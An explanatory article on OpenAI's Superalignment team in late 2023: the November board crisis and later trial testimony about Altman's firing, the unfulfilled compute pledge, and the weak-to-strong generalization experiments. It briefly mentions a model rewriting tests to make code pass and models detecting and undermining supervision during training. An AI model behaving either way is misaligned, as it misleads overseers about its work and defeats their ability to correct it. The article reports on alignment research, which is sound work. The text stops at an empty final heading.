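# OpenAI's Superalignment team from October to December 2023: the board crisis, the weak-to-strong paper and the Fast Grants

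## The Superalignment team, OpenAI's board and the five days in November 2023

The Superalignment team was a research group at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. From July 2023 to May 2024, it worked on how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In November 2023 Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike and sat on OpenAI's board, joined three other directors in firing the chief executive, Sam Altman. Three days later Sutskever said publicly that he regretted it. People disagree about whether concern for AI safety caused the firing and how the crisis affected the team. In December the team published its first paper, on whether a weak AI model can usefully supervise a stronger one. People also disagree about how much the paper's experiments reveal about supervising machines more capable than any person.

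### Alignment and the limits of human feedback

Alignment is the work of making an AI system do what people intend. Even a very capable system can fail to do this. For example, a model told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI much smarter than humans, and superalignment is OpenAI's word for the problem of aligning one. Sutskever and Leike announced the team in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), where they wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive within the decade. They chose the term "superintelligence" over the more familiar "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly software that can reason as people do, to stress a much higher level of capability.

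The standard alignment technique in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, which gives it knowledge but no particular inclination to be helpful. Its developers then have it produce several answers to the same request, and human raters mark which answer they prefer. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. If the raters cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one, the reward model cannot learn the difference from their choices, and the language model can score as highly for the wrong answer as for the correct one.

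More careful raters can reduce this problem with everyday questions, but care may not help when the model is superhuman. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), the team's December paper, gives the example of a superhuman model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A rater could not follow the code well enough to judge whether it does what the user wanted or is safe to run, and a rater who approved it anyway would be training the model to write code that looks right. For this reason Sutskever and Leike wrote in July that existing alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". They added in a footnote that other assumptions might fail too, including the assumption that models cannot detect and undermine supervision during training. Their argument was about future systems, and they had no superhuman model on which to test it.

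### The plan of July 2023

OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023. Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, made superintelligence alignment his core research focus. Leike was already head of alignment, and most of his existing team moved with him, as he wrote in a post that appears in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The earlier team had worked on training models with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate other models, and training them to do alignment research.

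The last of these became the centre of the new plan. The team would build one "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system able to do the work of people like Leike, and then use large amounts of computing power to multiply its output. Leike discussed the idea in July 2023 on a podcast, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), whose host summed it up as building a trustworthy AI researcher and then using it to solve the rest of the problem. The plan was attractive because humans would only have to align a system of about their own ability, and that system would work on aligning smarter ones. Much of the difficulty lies in making the automated researcher trustworthy, since nobody could rely on its results until somebody had aligned it.

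OpenAI therefore set out three stages of work on that first system:

- The team needed a training method for tasks that people find hard to judge. One approach was scalable oversight, in which AI systems help humans evaluate the work of other AI systems. Another was to study generalization, meaning how a model extends what it learned from supervised tasks to tasks that nobody can supervise. The December paper belongs to this second line of research.
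- Researchers would then check the resulting model by automating the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs in its internal workings.
- To test the whole process, they would train misaligned models on purpose and see whether their methods caught them.

The team aimed to solve "the core technical challenges" in four years, by the middle of 2027. Sutskever and Leike called this goal incredibly ambitious and did not promise success. They also required any solution to come with evidence and arguments that convinced other machine-learning and safety researchers.

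For this work, OpenAI pledged 20% of "the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years. Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train and run large models. Leike remarked at the time that 20% "is not a small amount". The pledge covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured. OpenAI (2023) made the cut-off explicit that October, in an update for the British government's AI Safety Summit, by referring to the compute it "had secured by June 2023". If the company's total supply later grew fourfold, the promised amount would be 5% of it. The compute was also meant for superintelligence alignment in general, rather than for the Superalignment team alone. OpenAI expected many teams to work on the problem, with Superalignment as its "chief basic research bet". The announcement gave no figure in chips or dollars that outsiders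 could use to check delivery, and Fortune (2024) later reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge.

Superalignment was separate from Preparedness, a team that OpenAI announced in October 2023 under Aleksander Madry. Preparedness was set up to measure and guard against catastrophic risks from OpenAI's most advanced models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, while Superalignment looked for ways to control systems that did not yet exist.

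### A nonprofit board in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure would let them raise the money while serving the mission. They therefore created a "capped-profit" company underneath the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and the nonprofit would own anything beyond it. For the first investors the limit was 100 times the sum invested, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion.

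The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came before their own financial interests. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at a time, and those who did could not vote on decisions in which investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors had no power to replace the directors, which large shareholders in an ordinary company usually have. Even Microsoft, the biggest backer, which had pledged as much as $13 billion, lacked this power and had no seat on the board. Microsoft did have a say over releases through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body whose approval either company needed before deploying a model above a certain level of capability. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, was the first model the DSB reviewed.

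In early November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, a cofounder who chaired the board. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The board had been larger until Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd resigned. OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove another director without warning or a formal meeting. A majority was four, so the three outsiders needed an employee's vote to remove Altman.

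Sutskever gave them that vote. He worked under Altman as chief scientist but could vote to dismiss him as a director. He was also running the research programme that OpenAI had presented four months earlier as its main attempt to control superintelligence.

### 17 to 21 November 2023

On Friday 17 November the board fired Altman on a video call that did not include Brockman. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had known since the night before. Microsoft got one minute's warning, according to *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*, a chronology the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compiled during the crisis. In a public statement the same day (OpenAI, 2023), the directors wrote that after a review they had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and no longer had confidence in him, but they gave no examples. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman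 as chair. He was supposed to stay on as an employee but resigned within hours. Three senior researchers also resigned, including Madry, the head of Preparedness. When staff asked Sutskever whether this was a coup, he said he understood the word but disagreed with it, though he conceded that the way the board had removed Altman was "not ideal".

Over the weekend, investors, executives and many employees pressed the board to bring Altman back and gave the directors two deadlines to resign, at 5 p.m. Pacific time on Saturday and again on Sunday. The press reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign. The talks stalled over who would replace them and whether they would issue a statement clearing Altman of wrongdoing. On Sunday, Altman went to OpenAI's offices at the invitation of Murati and other executives, and posted a picture of himself with a visitor's pass. By then Murati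 was trying to rehire him and Brockman. That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became the company's third chief executive in three days.

A few minutes before midnight in San Francisco, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted that Altman and Brockman, together with colleagues, would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. Microsoft was also ready to hire any other OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. OpenAI's staff could now leave together and keep working under Altman, with funding from Microsoft.

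On the morning of Monday 20 November, Sutskever changed sides. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he posted, adding that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite the company. The same morning, a letter from employees to the board became public. The signatories complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations. They wrote that they might leave for Microsoft unless every current director resigned, two new independent directors took over, and Altman and Brockman returned. Murati's name was first and Sutskever's was twelfth, although he was one of the directors the letter told to resign.

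Reported numbers of signatories differ mainly because the counts were taken at different times. Mowshowitz first recorded 505 of 770 employees, then a later claim of about 650. Fortune (2023) reported more than 500, out of a workforce it put at 700. People with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that 747 of 770, or 97%, had signed by the end of Monday (published in The Irish Times as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still holding out that evening and were willing to see how many signatories would actually quit.

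Shear had threatened to resign unless the board provided evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Late on Tuesday 21 November, already Wednesday on the US east coast, the board relented and OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive whom the staff letter had suggested as a director, would chair a new board with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only existing director to stay. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman returned to the company but not to the board, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events.

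The new arrangement took formal effect on 29 November, when Taylor (2023) posted that he had written to the company as chair. In their messages to staff that day, Altman and Taylor confirmed that Murati would return as chief technology officer, that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board, and that an independent committee would oversee the review. On 8 December Taylor named two WilmerHale lawyers to conduct the review.

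### Leike and the rest of the team

On the Monday, Leike posted publicly that he had worked through the weekend on the crisis and that the board should resign. His name was still missing from the staff letter when about 700 people had signed it, as were the names of several researchers close to him. Earlier in 2023, OpenAI had published a paper on using one language model to explain the inner workings of another. Nine of its authors still worked there in November, including Sutskever and Leike. Five of the nine had signed by then, compared with about 90% of the whole company. This is a small sample, some of the others may have signed in the hours that followed, and the paper's author list is not a list of the team. A missing signature also did not necessarily mean support for the board, since Leike had called for it to resign.

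Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team whom OpenAI had credited as a contributor to the July announcement, was among the very few employees who never signed the employees' letter, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

The crisis left the team's two leaders in different positions. In his message of 29 November, Altman listed "Jan" among the senior staff who were ready to run the company without him. He wrote that he bore Sutskever no ill will, and that they were still discussing how Sutskever could continue his work at OpenAI.

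## Whether AI safety was the reason for the firing, and what the crisis did to the team

Much of the detail the board left out of its statement on Altman's firing came out later, in a lawsuit about a different matter. Elon Musk, a cofounder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had improperly turned itself from a charity into a business. Lawyers for both sides questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, and in May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, heard testimony from Sutskever, Murati, Toner, McCauley and Altman.

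The testimony bears on three explanations of the firing. The directors may have stopped believing what Altman told them, or they may have disagreed with him about safety and the speed of development. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the directors were inexperienced and acted hastily on second-hand evidence. More than one explanation can be true, since a director might distrust Altman, worry about that mainly because of safety, and still act too quickly.

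### Altman's honesty with the board

Toner testified that the directors had no single cause in mind and used the phrase "a pattern of behavior" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley described the same two problems, along with complaints from senior managers. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). This was serious because the directors relied on the CEO to tell them what the company was doing.

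Toner traced the decision to an approach from Sutskever, who confided his own concerns about Altman. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records what followed. After Sutskever had talked with D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, one or all of them, most likely D'Angelo, he thought, asked him for supporting screenshots. He compiled a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak and thought Altman would stop the discussions if he learned of them. He also sent the board a memo criticising Brockman.

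Some episodes in the memo were about management and went back years. Sutskever wrote that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor refusing when Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Amodei later left to cofound Anthropic, a rival company.

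Altman told the jury that he was honest and that he disagreed with testimony depicting him otherwise. Sutskever stood by his accusation in court, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), although he had a financial reason to protect OpenAI. He valued his stake in the company at about $7 billion, and said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His persistence is good evidence that he believed the accusation, but it doesn't prove that each incident happened as he described it.

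Sutskever testified that he had backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed, and he called that step a "Hail Mary", according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*. His public regret in November 2023 should be read as regret about the consequences of the firing, not as a withdrawal of his reasons for it.

### Safety, speed and the Deployment Safety Board

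The day after the firing, *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023) linked it to a conflict over Altman's effort to make OpenAI the leading AI business, which some employees saw as a betrayal of its mission. Sutskever had clashed with Altman over how fast to develop AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024). Rumours also spread that a research breakthrough had alarmed Sutskever. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk wanted to know what had scared Sutskever "enough to want to fire" Altman.

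Sutskever's testimony makes it unlikely that a sudden scare caused the firing. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and at trial he said he had discussed it with Murati "for a long time". He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. A series of departures from the board created that majority, which can explain the timing without a breakthrough.

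There is better evidence that concern about safety built up slowly. The former director Shivon Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). McCauley said that doubts were growing about the nonprofit's oversight of the company just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever told the court that the way Altman behaved did not help OpenAI reach its large ambitions, and he counted building AGI safely among them. For all three, safety was a reason to care whether the board was getting reliable information.

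The two concerns overlap most directly in a dispute about the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which reviewed new models before release. Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the DSB's review. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati, asked under oath whether she believed he was telling the truth, answered "no". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review anyway (TechYes, 2026).

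Sutskever's memo had a section on this episode, with screenshots from Murati. The lawyers at his deposition linked the episode to GPT-4 Turbo, a version of OpenAI's leading model. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported the review, but under questioning he accepted that he had not known. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further, arguing that Altman had released the model without a safety review. If this was the model Murati was describing, her testimony contradicts Molo's claim. The evidence better supports the charge that Altman misreported a lawyer's opinion about a safety procedure. That is a complaint about honesty, made more serious because it concerned safety. Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related".

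A dispute over a release review is also different from a dispute over Superalignment's research on future systems. None of this testimony concerns the team's methods, its four-year goal or its share of computing power, so it does not support the idea that the directors fired Altman to protect the team's programme.

Sutskever and Toner also did not act as a settled safety faction. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such an article. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at least at one point supported her leaving. The next month he and Toner both voted to fire Altman.

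After the firing, Toner and Sutskever disagreed about what OpenAI's mission required. Executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with it. Her answer has some logic, since the nonprofit's duty was to humanity and it might be better to close a company that endangered people. Sutskever said that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but that his answer at the time was "definitely 'No'".

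That weekend the directors also discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever did not know which company had approached the other first. He recalled that he was very unhappy about the proposal and that Toner was the director who supported it most. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Toner's position suggests that she put the mission above the company's survival as an independent business. Both discussions took place after the vote to remove Altman, so they are weaker evidence of why she voted for it.

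The law firm WilmerHale investigated the firing for a committee of OpenAI's new board, interviewing dozens of witnesses and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. It also found that the old board's public statement had accurately described the reasons.

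This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the safety explanation, in which the directors thought that a particular product was dangerous or that development was moving too fast. Although the summary came from a committee of the board that had replaced them, and appeared alongside that board's declaration of full confidence in Altman, the two former directors did not dispute the cause in their reply. Techlife News' *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION* (2024) quotes Toner and McCauley as saying that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". They disagreed with the review about how serious the conduct was, since WilmerHale had concluded that it "did not mandate removal".

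### Second-hand evidence and a rushed decision

Much of the case against the board's methods comes from Sutskever's deposition. He testified that Murati had given him most or all of the memo's screenshots. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, then questioned him about claims he had not checked. The memo alleged that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever had not asked Lightcap about it. The memo also alleged that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman. Murati was again the source, and Sutskever said it had not occurred to him to ask Brockman.

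The memo did suggest people for the directors to interview, including Bob McGrew, a senior research executive, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up. He said that no new facts had changed his view of the DSB episode, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience "in board matters". He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the firing either way. WilmerHale likewise found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry, without notice to important stakeholders and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company.

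These admissions weaken the memo as evidence, because the many incidents it lists depended heavily on one person, Murati. She has since testified under oath that Altman had told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", that he had at times deceived her, and that he had undermined her and pitted executives against each other. Her first-hand testimony supports the memo's central complaint, but not its claims about Y Combinator or Stripe.

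Murati did not draw the same conclusion from it as Sutskever. She wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Her dispute with the board was therefore partly about the remedy, since someone could accept that Altman had misled colleagues and still think that firing him without warning was a mistake.

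The trial did not settle whether Altman had lied. An advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that she dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, and that the jury did not decide whether they had merit.

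Loss of trust is the best-supported reason for the firing. Concern about safety helps explain why trust mattered so much to the directors, and one of their examples of why they distrusted Altman involved a safety review. The board's inexperience explains how it carried out the decision and why the decision was reversed, but not what the directors had against Altman.

### The team without Sutskever

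The crisis left the Superalignment team without Ilya Sutskever, one of its two leaders. In December 2023 he still listed himself as chief scientist, but the newsletter article *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever Is Concerned that AI Could Get Out of Control* relayed a report that he was "in a state of limbo" while OpenAI's leaders decided on his future. A person told Bloomberg that he had stopped working from the San Francisco office.

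Some reports suggested that Sutskever went on leading the team remotely. People familiar with the team's work denied this to Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) and said that after Thanksgiving (23 November) he had no access to its work and no part in directing it. His absence is the clearest effect of the crisis on the team, because it followed immediately from his break with Altman. The team also lost its only representative on the board when he gave up his seat. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that she had worried at the time that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

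OpenAI continued the research after the crisis. On 14 December, just over three weeks after agreeing to Altman's return, it published the team's first paper and announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers. The team could still finish and release work, but the paper is little evidence of its prospects, since most of the research must have been done before the crisis.

### The missing compute

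The team's shortage of computing power is harder to attribute to the November crisis. About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. It drew on OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which was reassessed each quarter. The team could request extra chips between budgets, but managers routinely refused. McGrew delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2%.

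The pledge was vague, so a breach is hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. On the last reading, a small allocation in the first year would not have broken the promise. The pledge was also not for the team alone, so the team's budget doesn't fully show whether OpenAI kept it. Even so, OpenAI refused the team's requests for compute while the team's total use was far below 20%, and it closed the team with more than three years of the pledge left.

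Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to chips became worse after Altman's confrontation with the board, but another said the team had had the problem from the beginning. These accounts can both be true if the crisis worsened an existing shortage. That is plausible because sources told Kahn that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence inside OpenAI to argue successfully for its share. However, growing demand for chips elsewhere in the company could have had the same effect, and the sources were anonymous. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

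### The end of the team in May 2024

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike resigned shortly afterwards. On 17 May Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He said safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he disagreed with OpenAI about its "core priorities". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them. The company described the change to Bloomberg as integrating the team more deeply into its research. John Schulman, a cofounder, became scientific lead for alignment.

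The November crisis did contribute to this outcome, through Sutskever. It removed him from the team's work, and a person familiar with the situation told Bloomberg that his eventual departure was "the last straw" for Leike. It is less certain that the crisis caused Sutskever to leave OpenAI, or that his departure caused Leike's. Sutskever said in his deposition that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company, and in May 2024 he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI under Altman. Leike already had a series of disagreements with the company when Sutskever resigned.

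Those disagreements were about research priorities, which do not come up in the testimony about Altman's firing. In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman called for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models under development than on Superalignment's theoretical work on making future models safe. Leike's complaints and this reply show a division over the team's kind of work by May 2024, but they are not evidence that the same division led the board to fire Altman six months earlier.

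Other departures followed the crisis but had no clear connection to it. In the spring of 2024, OpenAI dismissed two members of the team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. It had already moved Izmailov to other work. Aschenbrenner attributed his dismissal to security concerns he had raised with the board. Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu had also left by late August, according to Fortune (2024), as had Schulman. By then, seven of the December paper's twelve authors had left OpenAI.

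## How the weak-to-strong experiment worked and what it found

The Superalignment team had no superhuman AI to experiment on, so in its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, it used a small language model to supervise a large one. The small model stood in for human overseers and the large one for a superhuman AI. Because the researchers knew the correct answers to the tasks, they could measure how well the large model did with a weak supervisor. Most earlier alignment research had either relied on theory and toy problems or studied people supervising the models of the day, whose work those people could mostly judge.

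In a preview talk on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* a few days before its release, Collin Burns, one of the lead authors, said he had conflicting intuitions about what would happen. The large model trains on the small model's answers, so it might simply learn to reproduce them, mistakes included. However, it has already learned a great deal from pretraining. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. In that case, the small model's answers only have to indicate which task to do, rather than teach the large model how to do it. Similarly, an experienced doctor looking through X-rays that a first-year student had sorted, with some mistakes, could work out that the student was trying to separate broken bones from healthy ones, and then sort them better than the student.

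### Training and scoring the models

Each experiment involved three rounds of training:

1. The team finetuned a small model on ground truth labels, meaning correct answers, for one part of a dataset. This model is the weak supervisor. It then answered the questions in another part of the dataset, and its answers became the weak labels.
2. The team finetuned a large model, the strong student, on the weak labels. The student saw no correct answers during this training.
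3. For comparison, the team finetuned the same large model on ground truth labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task when it uses everything it knows.

The researchers then tested all three models on questions with known answers and calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

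Suppose, hypothetically, that the weak supervisor scores 60% and the strong ceiling is 80%. A student that scores 70% has recovered 10 of the 20 points between them, so its PGR is 0.5, or 50%. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

A higher PGR does not always mean a more accurate student, as a side experiment on image recognition shows. AlexNet, a network from 2012, labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy, and the team used its labels to train classifiers on top of two stronger networks. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 57.8%. The other was more accurate, at 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 41.5%.

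While developing their methods, the researchers repeatedly checked students against the correct answers. This could have led them to choose methods that happened to suit those tests. To limit the risk, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development.

### The models and the tasks

All the language models were base models from the GPT-4 family, trained to predict text but not put through RLHF. They shared the same general architecture and pretraining data. The largest was GPT-4, and the smallest used roughly a ten-millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The series did not include the released models GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so "GPT-2-level" means comparable to GPT-2.

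The team chose three kinds of task. The largest group was 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. The researchers turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is right, and balanced the yes and no answers so that guessing would score 50%.

For the second task, the models solved chess puzzles from the website Lichess. A model received the moves leading to a position and had to write the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student, and the test used 5,000 more.

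The third task was reward modelling, with data that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The model read a conversation with two possible replies and predicted which one a human rater had preferred. This task was the closest to alignment as OpenAI practised it, because RLHF uses a reward model to score a chatbot's replies. The team measured only how accurately the students predicted the preferences, and did not use the students to train a chatbot.

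### Results with plain finetuning

The students outperformed their supervisors in almost every combination of task and model size, even when the team simply finetuned the students on the weak labels. The gain varied a lot between tasks.

The best results came from the language tasks. PGR was above 20% even when a very weak supervisor trained a vastly larger student, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. It rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. In a later talk, also called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Pavel Izmailov, another lead author, said that in one comparison a GPT-2-level model scored about 62% and GPT-4 about 90% after training on ground truth labels. A student that closed half of this gap would score about 76%.

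In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, which is discouraging for superalignment, where the gap between overseer and AI may be very wide. The base models had already seen many chess games in pretraining, and finetuning on weak labels made some students worse at chess than a model of the same size with no finetuning, though they may still have outperformed their supervisors.

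Reward modelling gave the worst results. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. The team concluded from all its results that RLHF without additional work "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models". The version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* for the ICML machine-learning conference in July 2024 has the more cautious "may scale poorly".

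### The confidence loss

Plain finetuning rewards the student for agreeing with its supervisor even when the supervisor is wrong. The team's most successful remedy, the confidence loss, also rewards the student for sticking to its own answer.

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's predictions are from a target, and training adjusts the model to make it smaller. In plain finetuning, the target is the weak label. On the language tasks this label is a probability: 0.4 means that the supervisor gives a 40% chance that the answer is "yes". The confidence loss replaces this target with a mixture:

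target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's thresholded prediction

Thresholding a prediction turns it into a 1 or 0, depending on whether it is above or below a cut-off. The number α is the weight given to the student's thresholded prediction. If the weak label is 0.4, the student's prediction becomes 1, and α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. The confidence loss therefore pushes the student towards "yes", whereas plain finetuning would have pushed it towards 0.4, a weak "no".

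The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore learns only from the weak labels at first, and its own predictions count for more as α rises. The team also set the cut-off so that exactly half of the predictions in each batch became 1. This matches the balanced datasets, but it requires some idea of how common each answer is and is practical only when there are few possible answers. Setting the cut-off this way made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models.

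With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost all of its ability. OpenAI said in its announcement of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that with this method, GPT-4 under a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain finetuning for smaller students, probably because a small student's predictions are less often right, so reinforcing them helps less. Burns said the gains were consistent on about three quarters of the language tasks, and Izmailov said results got worse on two or three of the 22 datasets. These tended to be ones where larger models did not reliably improve even with correct labels. The confidence loss did not help with reward modelling.

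The large gain could partly mean that the tasks were already easy for GPT-4. To test this, the team took seven of the language tasks and put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, with no finetuning. On many of the tasks, the largest models did about as well as they did after finetuning on correct labels, so it took little to bring out what they knew. They did worse when the weak supervisor had labelled the five examples. Finetuning on weak labels with the confidence loss generally beat prompting with weakly labelled examples, so the method still helped.

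Many other ideas produced no reliable gain. The team tried several standard ways of stopping a model from fitting its training labels too closely, and having the student rephrase the questions and answer them consistently. It also tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about, which helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later found weak-to-strong generalization in openly available models on 21 language datasets. Of the changes it tried, only a version of the confidence loss showed signs of consistent improvement.

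### Intermediate models and extra text training

For chess, the team tried a different remedy, called bootstrapping, because plain finetuning worked there only when the supervisor and student were close in size. In bootstrapping, a small model labels puzzles for a somewhat larger model, which then labels a fresh set for a still larger one. The team placed two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student. The idea resembles the team's July 2023 plan for an automated alignment researcher.

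With bootstrapping, chess accuracy kept rising as the students grew, whereas with plain finetuning it had levelled off. PGR improved most for the larger students. But in preliminary experiments, bootstrapping brought only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. This makes sense, because PGR on those tasks had not fallen as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so there was less to gain from smaller steps.

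For reward modelling, the team suspected that base models do not clearly represent what makes one reply better than another. It therefore added a step called generative finetuning, which trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations in the dataset before it was trained on the weak labels. The team included both good and bad replies and left out the human ratings, so this step gave the student no information about which replies people preferred.

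Generative finetuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. It also improves models trained on correct labels, so the team recalculated the strong ceiling with the same extra step, and the gain remained. The test still may not have been entirely fair, because humans or stronger models could have written some of the replies, and the student might have learned from them what good answers look like. Even with the extra finetuning, the student remained far from its ceiling.

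### How much the students copied

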